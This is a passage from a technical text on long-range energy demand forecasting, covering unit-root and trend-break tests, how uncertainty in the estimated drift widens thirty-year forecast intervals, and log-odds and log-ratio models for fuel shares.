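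Analysts often run both tests. If the ADF test rejects the unit root and the KPSS test does not reject the fixed trend, the evidence favours a fixed trend, and the reverse pattern favours a unit root. With short energy records, often neither test rejects, so the data are compatible with both a fixed trend and a unit root. In that case, an analyst who uses only the ADF test will difference the series, and one who uses only the KPSS test will not.

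### When a break in the trend looks like a unit root

Both tests assume a single straight trend. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests can fail to reject a unit root when the series actually fluctuates around a trend that changes once, in level or in slope. A longer record does not solve this problem, although it does help with low power.

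Suppose a country's energy use grew by 5 percent a year for 25 years and then by 1 percent a year for another 25, with no other shocks. The best-fitting straight line through the logarithm of consumption rises by 3 percent a year. Log consumption starts about 0.25 below this line, climbs to 0.25 above it by the time growth slows, and ends 0.25 below it again. Because it moves by only 0.02 a year relative to the line, about 99 percent of each deviation carries over to the next year. An analyst would conclude that shocks are practically permanent, although the only unusual event in those fifty years was the change in growth.

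The error also affects the central forecast. If consumption is now 100 TWh and continues to grow by 1 percent a year, it reaches 135 TWh in thirty years. A random walk with the average drift of the past fifty years gives 246 TWh. A single fixed trend gives about 315 TWh, because in that model consumption returns to the trend line as well as growing with it. Differencing once therefore makes the overestimate smaller but still leaves a large one. An analyst who also tests the yearly changes may find that they too seem to have a unit root, because their average fell from 5 to 1 percent, and may difference the series a second time unnecessarily.

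Perron applied his unit root test, which allows for a break, to 14 American economic series that Nelson and Plosser had studied. When he allowed for a one-time drop in level at the crash of 1929, he could reject the unit root for 11 of them. He also rejected it for postwar quarterly US output when he allowed for a change of slope at the 1973 oil price shock. He concluded that most such series fluctuate around a fixed trend, and that only these two events had lasting effects.

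In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews (1990) objected that Perron had treated the break dates as given. A researcher who knows the history will choose a date where the data appear to break, but a random walk also has stretches that look like breaks. Zivot and Andrews instead estimated the date from the data and used stricter critical values to account for the search. The evidence against a unit root weakened for many of the series but strengthened for several others, including industrial production and real national output.

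Even if Perron is right about the past, his result is of limited use to a forecaster. He could treat 1929 and 1973 as exceptions because they had already happened, but another such event may well occur at an unknown date during a thirty-year forecast period.

### What studies of energy data have found

In the best-known study of energy series, *Are shocks to energy consumption permanent or temporary*, Narayan and Smyth (2007) tested energy consumption per person in 182 countries for a unit root, using 22 yearly values for each country, from 1979 to 2000. They rejected the unit root at the 10 percent level for 56 countries, or 31 percent. The working paper of the same title (Narayan and Smyth, 2005) reported 29 percent without a trend in the regression and 37 percent with one.

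If every country had a unit root, about 18 of the 182 tests would still reject it by chance. The tests rejected it for 56 countries, so consumption probably returns to trend in some of them. The other 126 results are not good evidence that shocks are permanent. With 22 observations and a trend, a test at the 5 percent level has at least a 50 percent chance of rejecting a unit root only if φ is below about 0.39, which means that more than 60 percent of a shock disappears within a year. Narayan and Smyth also warn that the tests have low power. Their results could have arisen even if consumption returned to trend at a moderate speed in every country.

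They therefore also ran a panel test, which pools the countries to gain statistical power, and found what they call overwhelming evidence of stationarity. Pooling has two weaknesses. In many panel tests the null hypothesis is that every country has a unit root, so rejecting it may only mean that some countries do not. Countries also go through the same oil shocks and world recessions, so their 182 records contain much less information than 182 independent records would.

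Other panel studies disagree with each other. According to a table of earlier results in *Mean Reverting Behavior of Energy Consumption*, Chen and Lee found energy use in 104 countries from 1971 to 2002 to be stationary after allowing for breaks. Hsu and colleagues applied another panel test to 84 countries from 1971 to 2003 and found the opposite. The periods are almost the same, so the difference must come from the methods or the choice of countries. The table also lists Altinay and Karagol's finding that Turkish energy use from 1950 to 2000 was stationary, based on a test that allows for a break. Erdogdu, however, differenced Turkish electricity consumption twice.

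Smyth (2013) surveyed this literature in *Are fluctuations in energy variables permanent or transitory* and concluded that results depend on the method and the type of energy. Narayan and Smyth (2014) warned in *Applied Econometrics and a Decade of Energy Economics Research* that most new applied studies in this and related areas were adding nothing to what was already known.

The way a test models breaks can change its result for the same data. Magazzino and Cai (2019), in *Are Shocks to Natural Gas Consumption Transitory or Permanent*, studied gas consumption in the G7 countries from 1965 to 2016. Traditional tests with sharp breaks indicated a unit root in all seven. With their own way of modelling breaks, they found a unit root only in Canada, France, Italy and the United States. They infer that policies to reduce energy use will have only temporary effects in most of the sample, but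 their results would support this for only three of the seven countries. The inference is doubtful even for those three, because the tests measure how quickly past disturbances faded, and a law that stays in force for decades is closer to a change in the trend than to a disturbance around it.

### Shocks that fade very slowly

Some researchers avoid choosing between d = 0 and d = 1 by allowing d to be a fraction. If d is between zero and one, shocks fade, but much more slowly than in the model with a constant φ. With d = 0.8, 54 percent of a shock remains after ten years and 43 percent after thirty. With φ = 0.8 and no differencing, the figures are 11 percent and 0.1 percent.

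Asturias Schaub, Gil-Alana and Leiva (2025), in *Fractional integration and energy demand*, estimated d for primary energy consumption in 12 Latin American countries and subregions, using yearly data from 1965 to 2023. They found that shocks fade in only three: Ecuador (d = 0.78), Colombia (0.80) and Central America (0.84). In the rest, they could not rule out permanent effects. For consumption per person, they found that shocks fade only in Colombia (0.71) and Central America (0.69).

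They then replaced the straight trend with a flexible curve. The estimate fell to 0.66 for both Colombia and Ecuador and to 0.58 for Central America, and Peru joined the group with 0.38. This is similar to Perron's result, because a trend that can bend absorbs movements that would otherwise count as lasting shocks. Part of the change may also come from their use of exajoules instead of logarithms, since steady percentage growth is a curve in exajoules. A flexible curve is more useful for describing the past than for forecasting, because the data do not show how it will bend after the last observation.

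### Choosing d for a long forecast

The case for trend reversion is strongest when the last observation is unusual. If the record ends in a deep recession with consumption 6 percent below trend, a random-walk forecast stays 6 percent below the old path for all thirty years. This error is avoidable if the recession was temporary. The panel results and the tests that allow for breaks are also some evidence that ordinary disturbances in energy use fade in many countries.

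The case for differencing by default is that wrongly assuming a fixed trend usually does more harm than wrongly differencing. If the trend is not fixed, a model that assumes it is will forecast a return to a path that no longer exists, with an interval that is much too narrow at long horizons. Differencing once when the trend is fixed makes the interval too wide and puts the central forecast off by roughly the size of the latest deviation from trend. For a planner deciding how much spare capacity to build, too wide an interval is usually the safer error. Evidence for fixed trends in energy use also tends to depend on allowing for breaks, and a trend that breaks every few decades is an unreliable basis for a thirty-year forecast.

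For most national energy series, d = 1 is therefore a sensible starting point. This argument does not justify d = 2, which implies that changes in the growth rate are permanent. Before differencing twice, an analyst should check whether a single break in the growth rate explains the data just as well.

An analyst who starts from d = 1 can still consider the alternative. The econometrician Stock's handbook chapter on unit roots and breaks includes decision-theoretic classification, in which the analyst weighs the two descriptions against each other and doesn't choose either one merely because a test failed to reject it.

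A forecaster can also average the two models. The simplest way is to give each model a probability, draw many simulated futures from each in that proportion, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent. For the invented country at thirty years, the interval is 0.91 to 1.10 times the central forecast under the fixed trend and 0.72 to 1.38 under the random walk, in which shocks are permanent. Giving the models equal probabilities produces an interval of 0.76 to 1.31. If the random walk has a probability of only 25 percent, the interval is still 0.81 to 1.23, more than twice as wide in logarithms as the fixed trend's.

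Averaging the limits of the two intervals with equal probabilities also gives 0.81 to 1.23, but this range would contain the outcome only about 90 percent of the time instead of 95. The probabilities are partly a matter of judgement, since a record too short for a reliable test is also too short to determine them precisely. A forecaster who publishes the two separate intervals next to the combined one lets readers apply their own probabilities.

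## What a short record adds to the uncertainty

So far, we have assumed that the invented country's average growth is exactly 2 percent a year and its σ exactly 3 percent. A real analyst has to estimate both from a few decades of data. Over a long horizon, the error in average growth matters most, because the forecast repeats it every year. If the estimate is half a percentage point too low, the forecast is 5 percent too low after ten years and 14 percent too low after thirty.

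### Error in the drift

For a random walk with drift, the analyst estimates the drift as the average of the n yearly changes in the record. If the true drift is μ and the estimate is μ̂, the forecast error at horizon h has two parts:

h(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next h shocks

The average of n independent shocks has variance σ²/n, so the first part has variance h²σ²/n. The second part has variance hσ², as it does when the drift is known. The shocks that distorted the estimate are all in the past and are independent of future ones, so the two variances add up to

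σ²(h + h²/n)

*Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) gives the forecast error variance for a random walk with estimated drift as hσ²(1 + h/n), where h is the forecast horizon, n is the length of the record and σ² is the variance of each shock. Future shocks contribute hσ², and error in the estimated drift adds h/n times that amount. When the horizon is as long as the record, the two contributions are equal, and the forecast interval is 1.41 times as wide in logarithms as it would be if the drift were known. At longer horizons, the drift error contributes more than the future shocks.

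With a known drift, the invented country's thirty-year interval was 0.72 to 1.38 times the central forecast. If the analyst estimates the drift from 50 yearly changes, h + h²/n is 30 + 18 = 48, and the interval widens to 0.67 to 1.50. With only 20 changes, the sum is 30 + 45 = 75, and the interval is 0.60 to 1.66. Around a central forecast of 182 TWh, that is a range of 110 to 303 TWh.

The drift error is hard to notice at short horizons. With 50 changes, it widens the one-year interval by only 1 percent and the ten-year interval from 0.83–1.20 to 0.82–1.23. A model can therefore perform well in tests of one-year forecasts even if its drift is too uncertain for a thirty-year forecast.

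A short record also limits what a forecaster can know about average growth. If the drift is known, the range for average growth keeps narrowing as the horizon lengthens. If the drift is estimated from 20 changes, the range always extends at least about 1.3 percentage points either side of the estimate. The lower limit for consumption then stays below today's 100 TWh until the sixteenth year, compared with the ninth when the drift is known.

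### An estimate from two data points

The yearly changes add up to the last value minus the first, so the average change is that difference divided by n. The values in between cancel out, and only two points determine the drift, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?*

An unusual final year therefore affects both the starting point and the slope of the forecast. Suppose a record of 20 annual changes ends in a recession, with consumption 6 percent below normal. The forecast then starts 6 percent too low. Spread over the 20 changes, the shortfall also lowers the slope by 0.3 percentage points a year, which takes off another 9 percent over thirty years. The two effects together lower the thirty-year forecast by about 14 percent. If the drop in consumption turns out to be permanent, the lower starting point is correct, but the lower slope may still be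 an error.

The choice of the first year matters just as much. Nau draws a line between the first and last values of the S&P 500 share index from 1950 to 2009 and gets average growth of 6.9 percent a year. He points out that other start and end dates give quite different rates, because the index grew fast in the 1950s and stagnated in the 1970s.

For a random walk, fitting a regression line through all the values estimates growth slightly less precisely than using only the first and last values, because the slope of the line has a variance of about 1.2σ²/n, according to Clements and Hendry. The larger problem is that the regression output makes the slope look far more precise than it is. They simulated random walks of 100 values with 2.5 percent average growth and shocks of 5 percent. The standard error reported for the slope averaged 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates had a standard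 deviation of 0.51 points across simulations.

### When the trend is fixed

The analyst must also estimate the slope when a series returns to a fixed trend. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, found that estimation error makes the forecast variance grow with the square of the horizon for both a fixed trend and a random walk. The forecast interval around a fixed trend therefore keeps a constant width only if the analyst knows the trend line exactly.

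For deviations that last a single year, Clements and Hendry give the variance as approximately

σ²(1 + 4/n + 12h/n² + 12h²/n³)

where n is here the number of yearly values. With σ = 3 percent and a horizon of thirty years, the interval is 0.94 to 1.06 times the central forecast if the line is known, 0.93 to 1.07 with 50 values and 0.90 to 1.12 with 20. Even the last of these is much narrower than the random walk's 0.60 to 1.66.

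Sampson concluded that uncertainty grows at the same rate in the fixed-trend and random-walk models at very long horizons. Clements and Hendry object that this holds only if the record stays the same length while the horizon increases without limit. If the record also lengthens, however slowly, the random walk's variance eventually becomes vastly larger than the fixed trend's. A planner's record has a fixed length on the day of the forecast, so Sampson's assumption is reasonable in practice. But variances that grow at the same rate can still differ greatly in size, so the choice between the two models remains important, and unit-root tests often cannot settle it.

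### Error in σ and in the other coefficients

The estimate of σ is uncertain too. If the true value is 3 percent, 95 percent of records with 20 changes give an estimate between about 2.1 and 3.9 percent. With 50 changes, the range is 2.4 to 3.6 percent. An analyst who gets 2.1 percent will publish an interval that is much too narrow at every horizon.

The standard correction replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for the chance that the estimate of σ is too low. Farmer and Lafond derive this for the random walk with drift. The multiplier is 2.01 with 50 changes, 2.09 with 20 and 2.78 with only five. For the invented country, the thirty-year intervals are:

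| Yearly changes in the record | Standard error of the drift | Interval, σ known | Interval, σ estimated as 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 points | 0.60–1.66 | 0.58–1.72 |
| 33 | 0.52 points | 0.64–1.56 | 0.63–1.59 |
| 50 | 0.42 points | 0.67–1.50 | 0.66–1.52 |
| 100 | 0.30 points | 0.69–1.44 | 0.69–1.45 |
| Drift known exactly | 0 | 0.72–1.38 | – |

Error in the estimated drift widens the interval much more than the correction for σ does. Software does not always include this drift error. According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, one R package includes it in the rwf function but not in the Arima function.

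If growth carries over from year to year, each past shock distorts the drift estimate more. With φ = 0.3, the thirty-year interval was 0.63 to 1.57 when the drift was known, and it widens to about 0.56 to 1.77 when the drift is estimated from 50 changes.

That still treats φ as known. With 50 changes, its standard error is about 0.13, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.04 to 0.56. The permanent effect of a shock is 1/(1 − φ) times its original size, so this multiplier could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.3. The width of a long-range interval is almost proportional to the multiplier.

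An error in φ has much less effect on the central forecast of growth. In *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, Galbraith (1999) simulated a series that returns to its average and compared two forecasts of it, one from a fitted model with two autoregressive coefficients and one that used the average of the past data. With 100 observations, the model's mean squared error twenty steps ahead was only 0.9 percent higher than the average's. With 400 observations, the difference was 0.02 percent.

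### A test on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against the recorded costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the preceding five yearly changes and forecast up to twenty years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. The mean squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to h + h²/n, as predicted, but were about twice as large as the formula for independent shocks implied.

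Allowing each shock to carry over into the next year removed the gap, with a moving-average coefficient of 0.63. Part of this correlation may come from using yearly averages, which can make successive changes look related even when the underlying shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond also chose 0.63 to match the errors. Their estimates from the individual technologies averaged only 0.27, so the higher value probably also compensates for other faults in the model.

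The test is good evidence for how the errors grow, but it is limited as evidence about energy consumption for two reasons. It used costs, which may behave differently from consumption. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. They based that selection on the same years they were forecasting, which tends to remove cases in which an early decline later stopped or reversed.

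### Monthly data and longer records

Monthly data multiply the number of observations by twelve, but they barely improve the estimate of the drift. If yearly growth averages μ, monthly growth averages μ/12. If the monthly shocks are independent, each has a variance of σ²/12. The average over the 12n months in the record has a variance of

(σ²/12)/(12n) = σ²/(144n)

To convert monthly growth to a yearly rate, the analyst multiplies it by 12, which multiplies the variance by 144. The variance of the yearly drift estimate is then σ²/n, the same as with annual data, because the estimate depends only on the first and last values and the extra monthly readings all lie between them.

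Merton (1980) proved in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* that, for share prices, the precision of an estimated average return depends on the length of the period and not on the number of observations in it. More frequent observations do make the estimated variance of returns more precise. Merton calculates that the error in a variance estimate from annual data is about nineteen times as large as in one from daily data over the same years.

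Monthly energy data could improve the estimate of σ. With twenty years of independent monthly shocks, the likely range of estimates would shrink from 2.1–3.9 percent to about 2.7–3.3 percent. The actual benefit is smaller because many monthly shocks are temporary. A cold January, for example, raises heating demand that month but not in June. An analyst who treats such shocks as permanent will overestimate the uncertainty decades ahead.

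Only a longer record can make the drift estimate much more precise. Halving its standard error takes four times as many years of data, so an analyst with 20 yearly changes would need 80. A country that became independent around 1990 will not have 80 until about 2070.

### Whether to use old data

Some countries have long records, but the early years may come from a different economy. A record that starts in 1925 includes years when most households had no refrigerator and many had no electricity. Using those years reduces the random error in the estimated drift but introduces a systematic error if average growth has changed since.

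Suppose the invented country has 100 yearly changes, and the analyst suspects that growth shifted 25 years ago. Estimating growth from only the last 25 changes gives a standard error of 0.60 percentage points. Using all 100 reduces it to 0.30 points but biases the estimate by three quarters of any difference between the old and new growth rates. The full record has the lower mean squared error only if the two rates differ by less than about 0.7 points.

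The analyst cannot measure the difference that precisely, because the standard error of the difference between the two averages is also 0.7 points. A test at the 5 percent level detects a change only when the measured difference is about 1.4 points or more. The old data can therefore make the forecast worse without the analyst being able to tell from the record. In many of these cases, the analyst has to decide using knowledge from outside the series, for example that electrification is complete or that heavy industry has left.

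In Farmer and Lafond's technology data, forecast errors fell steadily as the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. The pattern was similar up to 35 changes, though only five technologies had enough data to test that many. This favours using all the data when there is no particular reason to suspect a break, but the data did not include century-long records, in which breaks are more likely.

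A compromise is to give old years less weight. If each year counts 5 percent less than the one after it, even an endless record gives a drift estimate only as precise as one from 39 equally weighted years. The thirty-year forecast interval therefore stays wider than it would be with a century of equally weighted data, which is reasonable if growth rates change slowly over time.

### World energy demand since 1900

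In *Aggregated World Energy Demand Projections*, Mauleón (2021) used a long record, with yearly data from 1900 to 2017, to forecast world energy demand in 2050. His main aim was to check the demand figures in published plans for a low-carbon energy system. His model is a regression on world GDP and population, not an ARIMA model, but he had to make the same choice about old data.

In the version he used for forecasting, a 1 percent rise in GDP increases primary energy use by only 0.02 percent in the same year, but by 0.67 percent in the long run. Each year closes about 5 percent of the remaining gap. Faster population growth also raises demand. He multiplied the forecasts by 0.7 to convert them to final energy, which was 387 exajoules (EJ; one EJ is about 278 TWh) in 2017. He assumed four combinations of future growth:

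| GDP growth | Population growth | Final energy in 2050 | Upper limit, 80% | Upper limit, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 530 EJ | 784 EJ | 917 EJ |
| 3% | 0.5% | 577 EJ | 853 EJ | 997 EJ |
| 2% | 1% | 617 EJ | 912 EJ | 1,066 EJ |
| 3% | 1% | 671 EJ | 992 EJ | 1,160 EJ |

According to the model, demand has a 90 percent chance of staying below the last figure in each row, which is 73 percent above the central forecast. These limits are wide even though Mauleón leaves out errors in the estimated coefficients. For example, over 33 years of 3 percent GDP growth, a long-run response of 0.77 instead of 0.67 would raise the 2050 forecast by about 10 percent.

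The width of the limits comes mostly from the past variability of GDP and population, plus a smaller allowance for the model's errors. The variance formula does not include the horizon, so it would give the same percentage width for 2030 as for 2050. The limits therefore roughly indicate how variable the past century was, but they do not show how uncertainty builds up over time.

He also reports only upper limits. He calculates them as if demand, rather than its logarithm, followed a normal distribution. A two-sided 95 percent interval calculated this way would include negative demand. Converting his variance to a logarithmic scale avoids this. For 3 percent GDP growth and 0.5 percent population growth, demand then has a 10 percent chance of falling below about 310 EJ and a 10 percent chance of exceeding about 1,060 EJ.

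His forecast range extends low enough to include the final demand that the IEA (407 EJ) and the International Renewable Energy Agency (370 EJ) assume for 2050 in their low-carbon plans. The plans he compares assume 310 to 407 EJ, far below his central forecasts. He argues that allowing for uncertainty makes this gap even more striking, but demand could also turn out lower than his central forecasts. Those forecasts are still good reason to think that demand as low as the plans assume would require a clear departure from past trends.

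The 118 yearly values also contain less information than 118 separate observations would. Before 1960, the energy series has only one actual value per decade, and interpolation fills in the rest. Interpolation barely affects an estimate of average growth, which depends on the two ends of the record, but it removes most of the yearly shocks. These include the shocks of the Depression and two world wars, which are among the main reasons to want a century of data. Mauleón allows for smaller errors in the earlier period, but no adjustment can recover the missing fluctuations.

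Mauleón tested the model's stability by comparing the last 5 and the last 18 years with the earlier data. It passed both tests, the second narrowly, with a statistic of 1.79 against a limit of 1.86. The degrees of freedom he reports suggest that these tests used only data from about 1970 onward. If so, they do not show whether the economy of 1920 is a useful guide to that of 2050. He warns that unexpected breaks are the usual reason long-range forecasts fail, and he lists possible causes of breaks in both directions, from growing telecommunications to changes in lifestyle.

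### How many thirty-year periods a record contains

The most direct way to measure thirty-year uncertainty would be to compare growth across many past thirty-year periods. National records are too short for this. The IEA's 64 yearly values for OECD countries give 63 changes, enough for two separate thirty-year periods, and its 53 values for other countries are enough for only one. Even the world series from 1900 to 2017 covers only three.

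A record of 63 changes contains 34 overlapping thirty-year periods, but each shares 29 of its 30 changes with the next, so together they contain little more information than two separate periods. Testing past forecasts takes even more data, because the analyst also needs some years to estimate the model. If the first 30 changes are used for that, the OECD record has room for only one independent thirty-year test.

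One or two outcomes are too few to tell whether a 95 percent interval has the right coverage. If it does, two independent outcomes will both fall inside it about 90 percent of the time. If its real coverage is only 70 percent, both will still fall inside it 49 percent of the time. Testing many countries together provides more outcomes, but because countries share shocks, these outcomes provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

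## Forecasting a fuel's share of the total

Governments often set targets for a share, such as renewables as a percentage of final energy or electricity as a percentage of all energy use. A forecaster can apply the same ARIMA formulas to a share as to a total, but each share must stay between 0 and 100 percent, and the shares of all fuels must add up to 100 percent. Ignoring these limits does little harm when forecasting one year ahead, but it can produce impossible results when forecasting thirty years ahead.

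A fuel's share can also change when its quantity does not. If a recession cuts a country's energy use by 5 percent and renewable output stays the same, a renewable share of 20 percent rises to 21 percent.

### A share of 20 percent, thirty years ahead

Suppose renewables supply 20 percent of a country's final energy. Over 30 yearly changes, with shocks of 1.6 percentage points, the share has returned to where it started, so the estimated drift is zero. An ordinary random walk with drift, or ARIMA(0,1,0), gives a central forecast of 20 percent for every future year.

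The true drift may not be zero, so the forecast variance is σ²(h + h²/n), as it is for a total. With h and n both 30, this is 60σ². The standard deviation is 1.6 × √60, or 12.4 points, and the 95 percent prediction interval is 20 ± 24.3, or about −4 to 44 percent. The lower limit is below zero from year 24 onward, and the probability of a negative share in year 30 is about 5 percent under the model.

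Cutting the interval off at zero would remove the negative shares but would not fix the model, which would still assign the same probability to a change of 1.6 percentage points whether a fuel had 2 percent of the market or 50 percent.

The usual solution is to model the log-odds of the share. For a share p, the log-odds are

z = ln(p/(1 − p))

A share of 20 percent has log-odds of −1.39, 50 percent has zero and 80 percent has 1.39. Log-odds can take any value, and converting a forecast z back to a share with p = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) always gives a result between 0 and 100 percent.

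A small change in log-odds changes the share by p(1 − p) times as much. At 20 percent, a shock of 0.10 in log-odds is therefore equivalent to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.016, or 1.6 points. With shocks of that size, the standard deviation at thirty years is 0.10 × √60, or 0.775. The interval in log-odds is −1.39 ± 1.52, which converts to about 5 to 53 percent. At other horizons, again with an estimated drift of zero, the two models give these intervals:

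| Horizon | Model in percentage points | Model in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 to 23% | 17 to 23% |
| 10 years | 9 to 31% | 11 to 34% |
| 30 years | −4 to 44% | 5 to 53% |
| 60 years | −22 to 62% | 2 to 78% |
| 100 years | −45 to 85% | 0.4 to 94% |

At thirty years, both intervals are between 48 and 49 percentage points wide. Using log-odds removes the impossible values but does not make the forecast more precise. The log-odds interval widens as the horizon grows, and after a century it covers almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent.

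In the log-odds model, the size of a typical yearly change also depends on the share. A shock of 0.10 to the log-odds changes the share by about 0.2 percentage points when the share is 2 percent and by about 2.5 points when it is 50 percent. An analyst can check whether past changes in the share followed this pattern.

The choice of model also affects the central forecast when the drift is not zero. If the share had risen from 10 to 20 percent over the past thirty years, extending the change in percentage points would give 30 percent thirty years from now. Extending the change in log-odds would give 36 percent, with an interval of 11 to 72 percent. A constant drift in log-odds makes the path S-shaped: the share grows slowly at first, fastest around 50 percent, and slowly again as it approaches 100 percent.

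### Several fuels at once

Suppose the rest of this country's energy comes from coal and gas. Over the past thirty years, coal's share fell from 60 to 50 percent, gas stayed at 30 and renewables rose from 10 to 20. Three ways of extending these trends for another thirty years give different results:

| | 30 years ago | Today | Each share in points | Each share in log-odds | Log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
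| Coal | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Gas | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| Renewables | 10% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 106% | 100% |

The percentage-point forecasts add up to 100 percent because the shares' average past changes sum to zero. This works only if the analyst uses the same simple model and the same years for every fuel. Even then, the forecast for a fast-falling share can go below zero. Separate log-odds forecasts keep each share between 0 and 100 percent, but here they add up to 106 percent. Katz and Maierhofer (2025), in *Forecasting the U.S. Renewable-Energy Mix*, warn that forecasting each share separately, as is common with ARIMA, can produce values below zero or above 100 percent.

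Log-ratio methods satisfy both limits. The analyst chooses one fuel as a reference and models the logarithm of every other fuel's share divided by the reference fuel's share. With gas as the reference, the ratio of coal to gas fell from 2.00 to 1.67, and the same proportional fall takes it to 1.39. The ratio of renewables to gas doubled from 0.33 to 0.67, and doubles again to 1.33. If zᵢ is the forecast log-ratio of fuel i, its share is

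exp(zᵢ)/(1 + the sum of exp(z) over all fuels except the reference)

and the share of the reference fuel is 1 divided by the same denominator. Here the denominator is 1 + 1.39 + 1.33 = 3.72, so gas has 1/3.72, or 27 percent. With only two categories, such as renewables and everything else, the log-ratio is the same as the log-odds.

These methods fail when a share is zero, because zero has no logarithm. This often happens with new fuels. *Comprehensive Forecasting of California's Energy Consumption* (Moslemi, Clark and colleagues, 2023) uses Californian data in which solar and wind are zero until 1989. One alternative is to take the square root of each share, which works for zeros. The squares of these roots add up to one, so each year's mix is a point on a sphere. *Spherical Autoregressive Models, With Application to Distributional and Compositional Time Series* (2022) applies this to yearly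 US electricity generation from 2005 to 2019 and reports a reasonable prediction for 2019, though this tests only one year.

Katz and Maierhofer tested a log-ratio model much more thoroughly, though only up to a year ahead. They forecast the shares of US renewable energy from hydro, geothermal, solar, wind, wood, waste and biofuels, using monthly data from January 2010 to January 2025. Their model relates each month's log-ratios to those of the previous two months and to the season. It then draws the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes positive numbers that add up to one. They made forecasts starting from each of 61 successive months and compared them with the actual shares.

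One month ahead, Katz and Maierhofer's model had a typical error of roughly 8 percent of a source's share, compared with about 15 percent for a forecast that copied the mix from a year earlier. At twelve months, the model's error was about 16 percent, slightly worse than copying, while a simpler log-ratio model with normally distributed shocks had an error of about 14 percent. On a score for the whole forecast distribution, Katz and Maierhofer's model was better than both alternatives at every horizon. Its 90 percent intervals contained 86 percent of outcomes one month ahead and 98.5 percent a year ahead, so the year-ahead intervals were too wide.

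A method that keeps forecasts within both limits can still get the trend wrong. In *An innovative MGM–BPNN–ARIMA model for China's energy consumption structure forecasting*, Suo, Wang and colleagues (2024) forecast China's energy mix to 2040 from yearly data for 2000 to 2022. They converted the square roots of the shares into angles and took a weighted average of three models' forecasts, giving ARIMA a weight of 54 percent. They forecast that coal's share would fall from 55.7 percent in 2023 to 53.5 percent in 2030 and 48.4 percent in 2040.

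Coal's share had already fallen to 51.4 percent in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. It fell by 1.8 percentage points in that year alone, nearly as much as Suo and colleagues expected over the seven years from 2023 to 2030. Natural gas and non-fossil sources together reached 30.4 percent in 2025, close to their forecast of 31.3 percent for 2030.

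### Adding up the fuels or forecasting the total

An analyst who needs both the total and its parts can forecast each fuel in energy units and add up the results, or forecast the total and divide it among the fuels. If straight-line trends are fitted to the same years, both approaches give the same total, because the average changes of the parts sum to the average change of the whole. If the trends are fitted to logarithms instead, the two totals can differ greatly.

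Suppose a country uses 100 TWh, of which 80 come from a fuel that has grown by 1 percent a year for thirty years and 20 from a fuel that has grown by 6 percent. Thirty years ago the total was 63 TWh, so it has grown by an average of 1.6 percent a year. Extending that growth gives 159 TWh in thirty years. Extending each fuel's growth separately gives 108 and 115 TWh, or 223 TWh in all. The sum is higher because the fast-growing fuel makes up a growing share of the total.

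At long horizons, it is usually safer to forecast total consumption first and then divide it among fuels. A new fuel grows quickly largely by replacing older ones, and the spread of solar panels does not by itself raise the amount of energy that households and firms need. Multiplying the forecast total by shares forecast from log-ratios ensures that the fuels sum to the total. Forecasting each fuel separately and adding the results is more useful when the analyst knows something specific about one fuel, such as the closing date of a country's last coal plants.

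Evidence from short horizons is more favourable to adding up. Shang, Han and Trück (2025), in *Forecasting Australian Electricity Generation by Fuel Mix*, forecast daily generation by fuel one day ahead in five Australian states. They used data from 2019 to 2023 and tested six methods on the last 457 days. The scores below compare each method's errors with those of a simple benchmark, and lower is better:

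| State | Each fuel separately | Total divided by average past shares | Total divided by forecast shares | Log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.133 |
| Queensland | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.092 |
| South Australia | 0.313 | 0.421 | 0.305 | 0.340 |
| Tasmania | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.159 | 0.192 |
| Victoria | 0.106 | 0.138 | 0.109 | 0.133 |

Shang and colleagues recommend forecasting each fuel separately in all five states, but in their own results, splitting the total according to forecast shares was slightly more accurate in South Australia and Tasmania. Using average past shares never gave the lowest error, and it would do much worse over decades because it keeps the mix fixed. Log-ratios were the least accurate method in three states. These results reflect the next day's weather and demand far more than long-term trends. The scores also measure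 errors in the individual fuels, so they do not show which method forecasts the total best.

The uncertainty of a sum depends on how the errors of its parts are related. If the forecasts for two fuels each have a standard deviation of 10 TWh and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 14 TWh. If one fuel tends to gain what the other loses, and the errors have a correlation of −0.5, the total's standard deviation is 10 TWh. Adding the two forecasts' lower limits together, and their upper limits together, implies a standard deviation of 20 TWh, which is correct only if both forecasts always miss in the same direction by the same amount.

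Moslemi and colleagues forecast that California's total energy use in 2031 will be about 2,330 TWh, with a 95 percent interval of 2,040 to 2,660. They model the total and each fuel separately, without requiring the fuels to add up to the total. They difference petroleum, gas and every renewable source once but do not difference the total. Apart from the effects of outside variables in the models, such as population and prices, shocks to most of the fuels are therefore permanent, while shocks to their sum fade. This is possible only if the permanent shocks to the different fuels cancel out.

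### The logistic substitution model

In the 1970s, two researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria proposed that fuels replace one another along regular S-curves. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, treated fuels as technologies competing for a market. Earlier work by Fisher and Pry had found that when one technology replaces another, the log-odds of its market share tend to follow a straight line:

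ln(f/(1 − f)) = αt + β

Here f is the share, t is the year, and α and β are constants estimated from past data.

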